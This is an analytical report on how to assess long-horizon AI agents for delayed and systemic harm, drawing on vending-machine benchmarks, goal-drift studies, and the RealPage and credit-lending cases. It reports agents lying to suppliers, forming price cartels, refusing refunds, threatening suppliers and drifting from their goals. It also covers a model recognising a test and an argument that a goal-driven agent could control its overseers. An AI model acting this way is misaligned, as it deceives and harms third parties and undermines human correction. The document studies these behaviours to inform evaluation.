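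Benchmarks labelled "long-horizon" don't necessarily test this question either. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for tasks with many stages, and tests how agents handle ambiguous requests and manipulation. *SchemeArena* (2026) comes closer. Giving four models an explicit long-term goal sharply raised their rates of scheming, to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure made little further difference. But the study compared this with giving them no explicit goal, so it can't separate the effect of having a goal from the effect of the goal being long-term.

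The hospitals could test directly whether planning ahead drives the behaviour by making the shortcut useful only after the current order. Suppose that raising the limit without permission would lose the agent five days of savings but increase its savings by 10% afterwards. The agent would then break even after 55 days. On 1 October, the hospitals would tell half the copies to cut costs until 31 October and the other half until 31 December, with everything else the same. If planning ahead drives the behaviour, the copies with the later deadline should raise the limit more often.

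Each run could end as soon as the agent made its choice, so the test wouldn't take three months. With about 75 runs for each deadline, the hospitals would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%. If the two rates were similar and well above zero, shortening the agent's deadline would probably do little to stop it from raising its own limit.

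## Observing agents over weeks and months

An agent that behaves well for 30 minutes may behave differently after months of work, once it has built up notes, habits and relationships with suppliers. A long trial lets an assessor check whether the agent gives something up now for a later advantage, whether its conduct gets worse over time, and whether anyone outside the task is harmed. Most of the public evidence comes from agents that run small shops.

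### Early models that broke down

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent finds wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and tells a second agent to stock the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, season, weekday and weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for 10 days in a row. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, but it can save as many notes as it likes.

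Each model ran five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, and o3-mini with an average of $907. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and on average its sales stopped on day 102.

The breakdowns usually began with a trivial mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock on the morning of that date, but the goods arrived later in the day. Waiting would have solved the problem. In one run, Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed, mistook the $2 daily fee for theft and wrote to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once and too early, then sent the supplier increasingly wild legal threats and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

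A full memory doesn't explain these failures. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between these two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

These models got worse with time, since all of them used their tools much less after about day 120. They showed little sign of investing for later. In its richest run, Sonnet built up a large stock of goods only because it kept ordering more when it could have restocked from storage. No real person received the threats, but in an actual shop a supplier would have had to deal with them.

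### Later models that keep going

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' follow-up to its original benchmark, fixes the length at one simulated year and makes the market harsher. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much. But the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline, so the breakdowns of 2025 don't reliably predict how these models behave.

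The agents' treatment of suppliers, customers and rivals is now the bigger concern. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares recent models that ran a vending machine alone and in an "arena", where several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

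| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

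Agreements between the agents didn't always last. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in one contest and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 also broke truces, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports. An assessor should record both the agreement and the prices that followed, because a cartel harms customers if it holds but mostly harms the rivals who kept to it if it collapses.

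The most successful model never lied, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but made less money. The models differ in too many other ways to conclude that honesty lowered its earnings.

The most likely example of an agent investing in a later advantage comes from June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is environment shaping, and it closely resembles the feared scenario in which the hospital agent makes a supplier dependent. But Fable 5 expected to profit from the sales immediately, so the plan doesn't show that it would accept a loss now to gain control later.

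There is no good evidence that these models' conduct worsens during the year. Andon Labs quotes lies from day 6, day 200 and day 303, but they come from separate runs and two models. On day 6, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. An agent that lies in its first week may negotiate that way from the start.

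In the latest result, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th at running a simulated vending machine for a year, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model suspected it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a shop it believed was real.

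*AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated supermarkets and online shops that other teams have built. These benchmarks score an agent mainly on its accumulated economic results, so a supplier's losses don't lower the score unless they also cost the agent money.

### Project Vend and other real businesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced it would end the discounts, but brought them back within days.

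The agent gave up future income to please whoever was asking, which is the opposite of investing for later. Customers got bargains at the shop owner's expense. The agent's conduct also didn't decline steadily. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person who would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer, but it soon returned to normal.

In the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better tools and added a second agent as its chief executive. Business improved, and the shop expanded to New York and London. The chief executive agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credit, which also gave money away. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that Anthropic made all three changes at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

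A related trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went worse. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). How people treat an agent can matter as much as its goal, and most simulations leave out people who mislead the agent for fun.

Newer models still struggle to run real businesses. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs started 15 online businesses, each with $1,000 and run by AI agents without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all of them had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports average losses of $203 for Claude Fable 5.2, which made 11 sales, and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon, which made one.

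Such a short trial favors the agent that does least. Money spent on advertising in the first three days counts as a loss, even if it would have brought in customers a month later. Evaluators therefore can't use the trial to distinguish an agent that invests money from one that wastes it.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied it in simulated stock trading. They stated a goal in the agent's instructions, then exposed the agent to competing objectives as it worked. Every model drifted to some degree. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the conversation.

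Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that they mostly kept to their goal in the same trading simulation. But when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued its behaviour. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. So if the hospitals upgrade their agent's model and keep the old notes, the new model could continue the old one's behaviour.

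The assigned goal can also conflict with a model's own values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke their instructions more often when those instructions went against values such as security and privacy. Violations also increased as the agents accumulated context.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that an agent's conduct can change during a run, but they weren't designed to test whether agents invest for later advantage, and only simulated parties could be harmed. They are also short compared with Vending-Bench 2, where a run produces at least 60 million tokens, 600 times the length over which the best agent in the 2025 study kept to its goal.

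Most of the misconduct in the vending simulations also isn't drift, because an agent that lies to a supplier for a lower price is still pursuing the bank balance it was told to maximise. If the hospital agent drifted, it might stop looking for low prices and perhaps treat the glove maker better. An assessor who checks only for drift would give a good mark to an agent that mistreated suppliers all year in pursuit of its assigned goal.

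### Why the planning horizon remains untested

Small numbers of runs limit all of these findings. Opus 5 formed cartels in all six games, which is fairly strong evidence of a habit, since a model that did so less than 61% of the time would have under a 5% chance of forming them in all six. Opus 5.5 avoided cartels in four games, but a model that joined them half the time would still have a 6% chance of the same result. The 30 times Opus 5.5 considered collusion and refused are better evidence than those four games.

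A second problem is that the victims are simulated, so the benchmark shows that a supplier accepted an invented price, but not whether a real supplier would have believed it, lost money or dismissed staff. TechRepublic rightly warns that a simulation doesn't prove that a model would behave the same way in a live business.

Most importantly for claims about long-term planning, none of these trials varies the planning horizon alone. Every agent in Vending-Bench 2 has the same one-year target. As the year passes, the agent collects more notes, knows its suppliers better and gets closer to the deadline, and any of these could change its conduct. An agent told to maximise a bank balance might tell the same lies with a one-week target. Research on unattended agents is also scarce. Of the 1,419 papers on long-running agents that Chen and colleagues first collected, only 10 dealt mainly with why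 such agents fail, how reliable they are or how people can oversee them.

### A long trial of the hospital agent

The hospitals should start with a simulation, because it lets them repeat the same year many times. They could use three versions of the agent:

| Version | Period over which savings count | Notes | What a difference from the standard version would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Until 31 December | Kept all year | |
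| Longer horizon | Three years | Kept all year | The effect of the planning horizon |
| Fresh notes | Until 31 December | Reset every month to the same supplier list | The effect of accumulated notes |

Each run should cover one simulated year, whatever period the instructions mention. With 25 runs of each version, the hospitals would have more than an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50% in the share of runs with a particular kind of misconduct. Detecting a smaller rise would take more runs.

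The cost is manageable if the simulation is small. Andon Labs reports that a year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the hospital agent placed two orders a day at about 30 steps each, a year would take about 21,900 steps, four to seven times as many as Vending-Bench 2. At the same price per step, 75 runs would cost $28,000 to $57,000 with GPT-6 Sol and about eight times as much with GPT-6 Astra.

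The hospitals should build the test from their own past orders and supplier emails, not from a published benchmark, so that it is harder for the agent to recognise. They should also let the agent's choices affect the simulated suppliers, because otherwise the simulation can't produce the harm the hospitals are looking for. For example, the glove maker should close if its sales stay too low for six months.

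A live trial should follow, with the agent buying some groups of products and people buying the rest. The hospitals should choose product groups that share few suppliers and randomly assign each group to the agent or to people. Dividing the trial by hospital would work badly, because all 20 hospitals use the same suppliers and damage to a supplier would affect both halves of the trial.

The agent should make purchases for 12 months, starting on 1 January, so that the hospitals see it both in January, when gathering resources is most useful to it, and in December, when it ignores most later costs. If they limit contracts to six months during the trial, another six months of observation, 18 in total, would cover every contract until it expires. The trial would then reveal little about the two-year contracts that the agent could otherwise sign, so people should keep signing those until a longer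 trial has covered at least one renewal.

A 90-day trial would be too short to reveal even many ordinary faults. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Faults typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. If a year-long run followed the same pattern, a fault in early March would surface in early November. Most of their runs lasted a few dozen steps or fewer, so this is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to save the agent's notes, emails and tool calls from the first day.

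Somebody also has to read those records. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer could check a random sample of the agent's negotiations every month against the true prices, using Andon Labs' definition of a lie, and should report the number of lies per negotiation. If the agent tells two lies in 40 negotiations in January and two in 10 in December, the count hasn't changed but the rate has risen from 5% to 20%.

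The hospitals should keep the same model throughout the live trial if they can. Opus 5 joined cartels in every arena game, and its successor refused to join any, so an upgrade can make months of observations out of date. If they have to change models, they should repeat the simulation first, with half the runs starting from the old agent's notes and half from a clean supplier list.

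## Tracing how small actions add up to system-wide harm

A trial can end with a supplier going out of business even though nobody can find a bad order in the agent's logs. To explain this, an assessor has to examine the agent's setting as well as the agent. Four mechanisms can turn harmless-looking actions into systemic harm: scale, feedback, shared models and harmful side effects on outsiders. They often occur together but call for different remedies, so an assessor should test for each separately.

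### Scale

A system acts at scale when it makes the same kind of choice in many places. Sometimes the total harm is just the sum of many small effects. The harm can be much worse if those effects together cross a threshold that none of them could reach alone.

Suppose a local glove maker has sales of $2.5 million a year, including $50,000 to each of 20 hospitals, and needs $2 million to cover its costs. If one hospital lets an agent move its orders elsewhere, the glove maker loses only 2% of its sales. It still breaks even after losing ten hospitals, but it starts losing money when an eleventh leaves.

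To test for scale, the assessor should estimate the effect at one site, multiply it by the number of sites, and ask whether anything would fail before the effect reached that total. The assessor can't learn this from a pilot at a single hospital, however long it runs, because the effect of one hospital wouldn't put the glove maker out of business.

### Feedback, and a loan that lowers a credit score

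Feedback occurs when a system's outputs change the data or people it deals with next. For example, if police patrol a neighbourhood more heavily because it has more recorded crime, they will record more crime there, even if the true rate hasn't changed.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a case in which decisions change people. A bank uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. In their simulations, borrowers who repay gain 75 points and borrowers who default lose 150. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the average change in a borrower's score is

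75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying therefore loses 15 points on average. The break-even chance is two in three.

The bank has a different break-even point. In one version of the model, it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money only if the chance of repayment is above 80%.

| Chance of repaying | Average change in the borrower's score | Bank's average result (profit on a repaid loan = 1) |
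| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −15 | −1 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |

A bank that simply maximises profit would turn down the first two borrowers, although the second would benefit on average. It would never make a loan that it expected to lower the borrower's score.

The harm appeared when the researchers added a rule intended to be fair, which required the bank to lend to the same share of Black and white applicants. Their model used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, and white people made up 82% of its population. Turning down many profitable white applicants would have cost the bank a lot, so it made many more loans to Black applicants, including some who were unlikely to repay, and the Black group's average score fell. A different rule, which equalised lending rates only among people who would repay, didn't cause this fall. Neither did the first rule when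 a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, because the bank then lent more cautiously to everyone.

This harm requires no planning. The bank in the model considers only the profit from the current round of loans and isn't trying to change anyone's score, but defaults lower the scores that lenders will use next time. Looking further ahead could even prevent the harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could predict how loans will affect scores, then choose the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting the loss of profit.

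Someone checking loans individually could easily miss the problem. Of 1,000 borrowers who each have a 60% chance of repaying, about 600 will repay and see their scores rise, but the group's scores will fall by a total of 15,000 points.

The model shows that delayed harm is possible without planning, but it isn't evidence that a real bank caused any. The researchers themselves chose how many points applicants gain or lose, covered only one round of lending, and assumed that a refusal doesn't affect an applicant's score. They also found that the fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, since it then lends to too few of them in the first place.

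An assessor can test for feedback by comparing the inputs a system receives in places where it has been making decisions with those from similar places where it hasn't. For example, a bank could introduce a lending policy in a randomly chosen half of its branches, then compare applicants' scores between the two groups of branches a year or two later.

### Shared models

Organisations that seem to decide independently may rely on the same model, so they may all make the same mistake or push a market in the same direction. This can be dangerous even if the model makes no more mistakes than the people it replaced.

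Suppose 20 hospitals use the same supplier, and each hospital's buyer has a 10% chance of wrongly dropping it this year. On average, two hospitals will drop it. If the buyers decide independently, the chance that ten or more will drop it is about 7 in a million. If all 20 hospitals instead use one model that makes the same decision everywhere, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that the supplier loses every hospital at once.

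The assessor should test whether users of the same model make the same choices at the same time more often than users of different models do. The test should allow for news that affects everyone, since a fire at a factory will make all buyers switch suppliers, whatever software they use. The hospitals should ask their vendor which other buyers in the region use the same model, because their own logs don't show this.

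### Costs that fall on outsiders

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks that mainly affect the people involved in an activity from those that spill over to others. Economists call harm to a third party an externality. An agent has no reason to avoid this harm unless its goal or rules account for it.

An assessor can test for this by including the cost to other people in the agent's goal and seeing whether its choice changes. If an order saves the hospitals $30 but costs other people $50, an agent that counts both would not place it. If the order costs others only $10, the agent would place it anyway, though the people who pay the $10 may still deserve compensation.

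A supplier's lost sale is weak evidence of harm to society, because another supplier usually gains it. The larger harm may come later, if the first supplier closes and the remaining one raises its prices. Chin calls such knock-on effects second-order and distinguishes them from externalities. The distinction is useful here because second-order effects can also hurt the organisation that started them, so the hospitals should look for later harm to themselves as well as harm to outsiders.

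### The rent-setting algorithm

Chan and colleagues illustrated systemic and delayed harm with a rent-setting algorithm from RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords every day. They cited a 2022 investigation by the journalist Heather Vogell and her colleagues.

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company confidential data about their rents and lease terms, which it used to train and run its pricing software. Each landlord then received recommendations that drew on its rivals' data. The software could accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's pricing advisers monitored whether landlords followed them. RealPage also trained landlords to offer fewer discounts, such as a free month's rent. According to the complaint, the company had about 80% of the market for this type of software.

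To see why coordination matters, suppose two landlords each have 100 apartments and rent out 95 of them at $2,000 a month. The table shows what happens if they raise the rent by $100.

| Who raises the rent | Apartments rented by a landlord who raises it | That landlord's monthly income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | | $190,000 |
| One | 87, because some tenants move to the other building | $182,700 |
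| Both | 93, because tenants have fewer cheap alternatives | $195,300 |

Two landlords may each be unwilling to raise the rent alone, even though both would gain if they raised it together. Shared software can let them do this without direct contact. One RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data could be used to identify when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

Economists disagree about the size of the effect. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that it added $70 a month, or a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under normal competition, which nobody can observe.

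RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents lower (The Real Deal, 2025). This may be partly true in weak markets, since Calder-Wang and Kim also found that buildings with pricing software cut rents more than other buildings in downturns. But buildings with the software raised rents more in good times, and a cut in a recession doesn't rule out coordination over the whole period.

The legal cases have produced large payments but no finding about whether the software raised rents. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). A judge approved the settlement in 2026, as WSOC-TV reported, but North Carolina's own case continued. The states have since asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage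 Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The settlements cover renters over more than seven years, and the defendants deny all wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund is less than a tenth of the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate for 2023 alone. A settlement also reflects each side's chances at trial and the cost of going to trial, so the gap doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

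All four mechanisms appear in the allegations. One company's software set prices for a large share of the market, and landlords received recommendations based on one another's data. The government also described a feedback loop in which more landlords brought in more data and made the software harder to compete with. Renters paid the cost but were not part of the arrangement between RealPage and their landlords.

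The software's goal-directedness probably contributed to the harm. RealPage described its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and the same data would have had a different effect in software built to fill empty apartments. But people chose this goal, persuaded landlords to join and checked that the landlords followed the recommendations.

There is much less evidence that long-term planning mattered. The software may well forecast demand months ahead, but the alleged harm doesn't depend on this. A program that looked only at today's rents could push prices up in the same way if it had the rivals' data and rules against lowering prices.

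The remedies in the federal settlement point in the same direction. As the Justice Department describes them, RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old
- avoid models that estimate the effects of location on any area smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limit price cuts or align competitors' prices
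- stop collecting confidential data through market surveys and discussing it at meetings
- accept a court-appointed monitor.

None of these terms limits how far ahead the software plans. This is only modest evidence that planning played no part in the harm, because antitrust law is concerned with coordination and would probably have led to similar terms either way. Still, people who use this case to show that agents with long horizons are dangerous need other evidence that the long horizons contribute to the danger.

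### How sensible orders could leave one supplier

The hospital agent could cause similar damage without sharing anyone's data. Suppose the region has four glove makers like the one described earlier. Each sells $1 million of gloves a year to the hospitals and $1.5 million to clinics and care homes, and needs $2 million to cover its costs. The agent moves all the hospitals' orders to one maker because it charges 2% less than the others.

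Every order is correct, and the hospitals save $60,000 a year. The other three makers are left with sales of $1.5 million each and close after 18 months. The remaining maker then raises its prices by 10%.

| | Before the agent | After the orders move | After the other makers close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals' yearly spending on gloves | $4 million | $3.94 million | $4.33 million |
| Clinics' and care homes' yearly spending on gloves | $6 million | $6 million | $6.5 million |
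| Makers offering a price | 4 | 4 | 1 |

By the time the makers close, the hospitals have saved $90,000. The higher prices cancel out those savings in just over three months. Clinics and care homes lose even more, about $500,000 a year, although they never used the agent. If the agent has signed a two-year contract at the old price, the clinics will also face the higher prices first, and the hospitals may not notice a problem until they renew.

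An agent that planned only one day ahead would do all of this. An agent that considered prices over the next three years might leave half of one rival's orders in place, which would keep the rival's sales at $2 million and cost the hospitals only $10,000 a year. If one competitor is enough to prevent the price rise, the hospitals would avoid it at very little cost. The problem here is a short planning horizon, as it was with contracts whose price rises after December.

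These figures are invented, and the chain could break at any point. An assessor should look for evidence about each link:

- **Do the orders move?** The other makers might match the lower price. The hospitals can track each maker's share of their orders every month.
- **Do the makers depend on those orders?** They might find new customers or cut their costs. The hospitals can ask each supplier what share of its sales they account for.
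- **Would closures raise prices?** Imports might keep prices down, or a new maker might open. The hospitals can check how many firms from outside the region have bid in the past, and how long a new supplier takes to get approval.
- **Who else would pay?** Some clinics may have long contracts of their own. The hospitals can ask a few small buyers what they pay now, then ask again each year.

If one step doesn't lead to the next, the later harm doesn't follow. With strong imports, for instance, the three makers might still close, but the hospitals would keep their savings. The closures would hurt the makers' workers but wouldn't do lasting harm to buyers.

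The damage may not show up in the agent's own data. Once three makers have closed, the agent receives only one quote for each order and can do no better than accept it. A dashboard that reports the share of orders placed at the lowest available price would show 100%.

### Where this account explains too much

Almost any technology that many people use has effects like these. Barcodes helped large shops take business from small ones, and shipping containers moved work from one port to another. A purchasing manager with a spreadsheet could also send every order to the cheapest glove maker, and the same suppliers would close. Anyone who condemns an AI agent because of the four mechanisms alone would have to condemn the spreadsheet too.

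The same mechanisms can have good or bad effects. Liu and colleagues proved that each of the two fairness rules can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the circumstances. A saving can spread through a large system as easily as a loss. An assessor who looks only for harm will find some in nearly every large system, and could miss a much larger benefit.

This problem is worse for larger claims. Some writers use similar reasoning to predict that small losses of human influence will add up until people no longer control their societies. Such a process would be so broad and slow that almost any bad trend could seem to confirm the prediction.

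The remedy is to make the account specific enough to be proved wrong. Before the agent starts, the assessor should write down who will be harmed, by how much, through which links and by when. No outcome could disprove "the agent may weaken the supply market", so the assessor could instead predict that at least two of the four glove makers will close within two years, and that prices will then rise by more than 5%.

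The assessor should also compare the agent with what would replace it. Suppose human buyers with the same instruction would have moved the orders more slowly, and the makers would have closed after 30 months instead of 18. The agent would be responsible for bringing the closures forward by a year, but not for everything that followed. If the buyers would have kept some orders with each local maker, the agent would be responsible for most of the damage.

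Twenty buyers would probably act differently from an agent. They are unlikely to all switch in the same month, and one of them might know the glove maker's owner and ask what would happen to the business. An agent can apply one rule to every order, every day, without anyone asking that question. The hospitals can measure the difference by giving the same quotes and instruction to the agent and to several experienced buyers, then comparing how much business each leaves with the smaller makers.

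## Deciding which explanation fits a harm

Suppose three of the region's four glove makers have closed and the hospitals want to know why. Their agent may have sent every order to the remaining maker because it had the lowest price each day, which fits the sociotechnical account. Or the agent may have concentrated its orders deliberately, because a maker that depends on the hospitals has to accept their terms later, which fits instrumental convergence. The closures look the same in both cases, but they call for different remedies. For example, shortening the agent's planning horizon would not help if it only compared each day's prices.

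| Question | Sociotechnical account | Instrumental convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the causal work? | The way a system interacts with people, incentives and institutions | The agent's choice of means, such as money or access, that help with its goal |
| Does the goal have to be wrong? | No, it can suit the owner perfectly and still leave other people out | Usually, though a good goal that the agent treats as beyond correction may be enough |
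| What does a longer horizon change? | It can add harm or prevent it | It makes more ways of gaining resources worthwhile |
| Who loses, and who gains? | Outsiders often lose, and perhaps nobody gains | People lose resources or control, and the agent gains them |
| What evidence counts? | A simple program in the same position does the same harm, or the harm depends on how many people use the system | The agent gives something up now for a later advantage, and stops when the advantage disappears |
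| What remedy follows? | Change the setting, for example by limiting how much of a market one system serves | Change the agent, for example its goal, horizon or permissions |

Checking who gained is often easier than checking what an agent planned. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption has the same effect. If the hospital agent had been building leverage, it should have ended up with better terms. Instead it gets one quote per order and pays 10% more. This is evidence against a plan, although a failed plan would produce the same result.

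Signs of dependence are also easy to mistake for evidence of harm. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, deferring to a model isn't a problem in itself. Whether it disempowers people depends on whether it, for example, distorts their picture of reality or leads them to make value judgements that aren't really their own. Buyers who have stopped checking the hospital agent's choices clearly rely on it, but an assessor would still have to show that someone was harmed.

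### Good goals and long horizons

Neither account requires malice, and the sociotechnical account doesn't require a wrong goal either, since it's reasonable for hospitals to want cheap gloves.

Arguments from instrumental convergence usually assume a flawed goal. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even a correct goal may not prevent harm. An agent whose goal is people's welfare can't serve that goal by destroying those people, but it might serve it by stopping the few who can overrule it from doing so. Suppose ten managers can overrule an agent that serves 100,000 people, themselves included, and everyone's welfare counts equally. Even if controlling the managers wiped out their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.01%. Controlling them would therefore serve the agent's goal if freedom from interference improved its expected results by more than that.

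The calculation assumes that welfare can simply be added up, that the harm is limited to the ten managers, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. But an agent that expects its managers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them in charge. Clark concedes that the argument shows only that the incentive exists, not how strongly an agent would act on it. Arguably, a correct goal would also give some weight to people's authority over the agent.

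Both accounts also predict that a longer horizon gives a system more reason to change its surroundings. The standard example is a recommender system that gains from changing what its users like, and two teams have reproduced this in simulations.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy news service in which every article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. They trained a recommender to predict clicks. In some runs they added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, even though the measure of success was the same. The researchers think this happened partly because the added selection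 step judges learners over a longer period than a single prediction, so it can favour those that have made their users easier to predict.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with others that maximised it over a longer period. They then rescored the content by users' initial preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

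| Recommender | Engagement | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with all three scores in its goal | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with all three scores in its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking further ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the content's value, judged by users' starting preferences, fell to slightly below zero. When the goal included all three scores, the long-horizon recommender did best on the two scores other than engagement, but lost 30% of its engagement. The longer horizon therefore strengthened whatever the goal rewarded, for better or worse.

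The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. So some of the shift did not require planning, even in a simulation designed to bring out the effect of planning. Both teams simulated users who could be changed, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The results show that the incentive can influence a recommender's behavior, but not how often this happens in real recommenders.

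Supporters of the two accounts may sometimes disagree because they assume different time horizons without saying so. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) traces the dispute over the power-seeking theorems to how people measure power, which goals they treat as likely and how far ahead they look. Two assessors who disagree about an agent should first check that they have the same period in mind.

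### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The accounts differ most over how AI could permanently damage humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive route, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity's prospects, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

On the decisive route, harm starts with one misaligned superintelligence, whose motive comes from instrumental convergence. The harm reaches almost every part of society and accelerates unchecked. On the accumulative route, many different systems cause local harm, which spreads along particular connections and gradually erodes society's ability to correct itself.

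Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left societies distrustful and fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments can no longer coordinate a response. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is poor evidence, though, that the damage would be permanent.

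She also recommends different remedies for the two routes. To prevent the decisive one, she proposes central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation. To prevent the accumulative one, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

How quickly a harm develops doesn't show which explanation is right. A power-seeking agent might need most of a year to make a supplier dependent, while automated traders with no plan can crash a market in minutes. The final outcome doesn't show it either, because the same outcome can come about in both ways. Clark describes a future in which people keep their formal authority but can never use it to any effect, and treats gradual drift and the choices of a single agent as independent routes to it.

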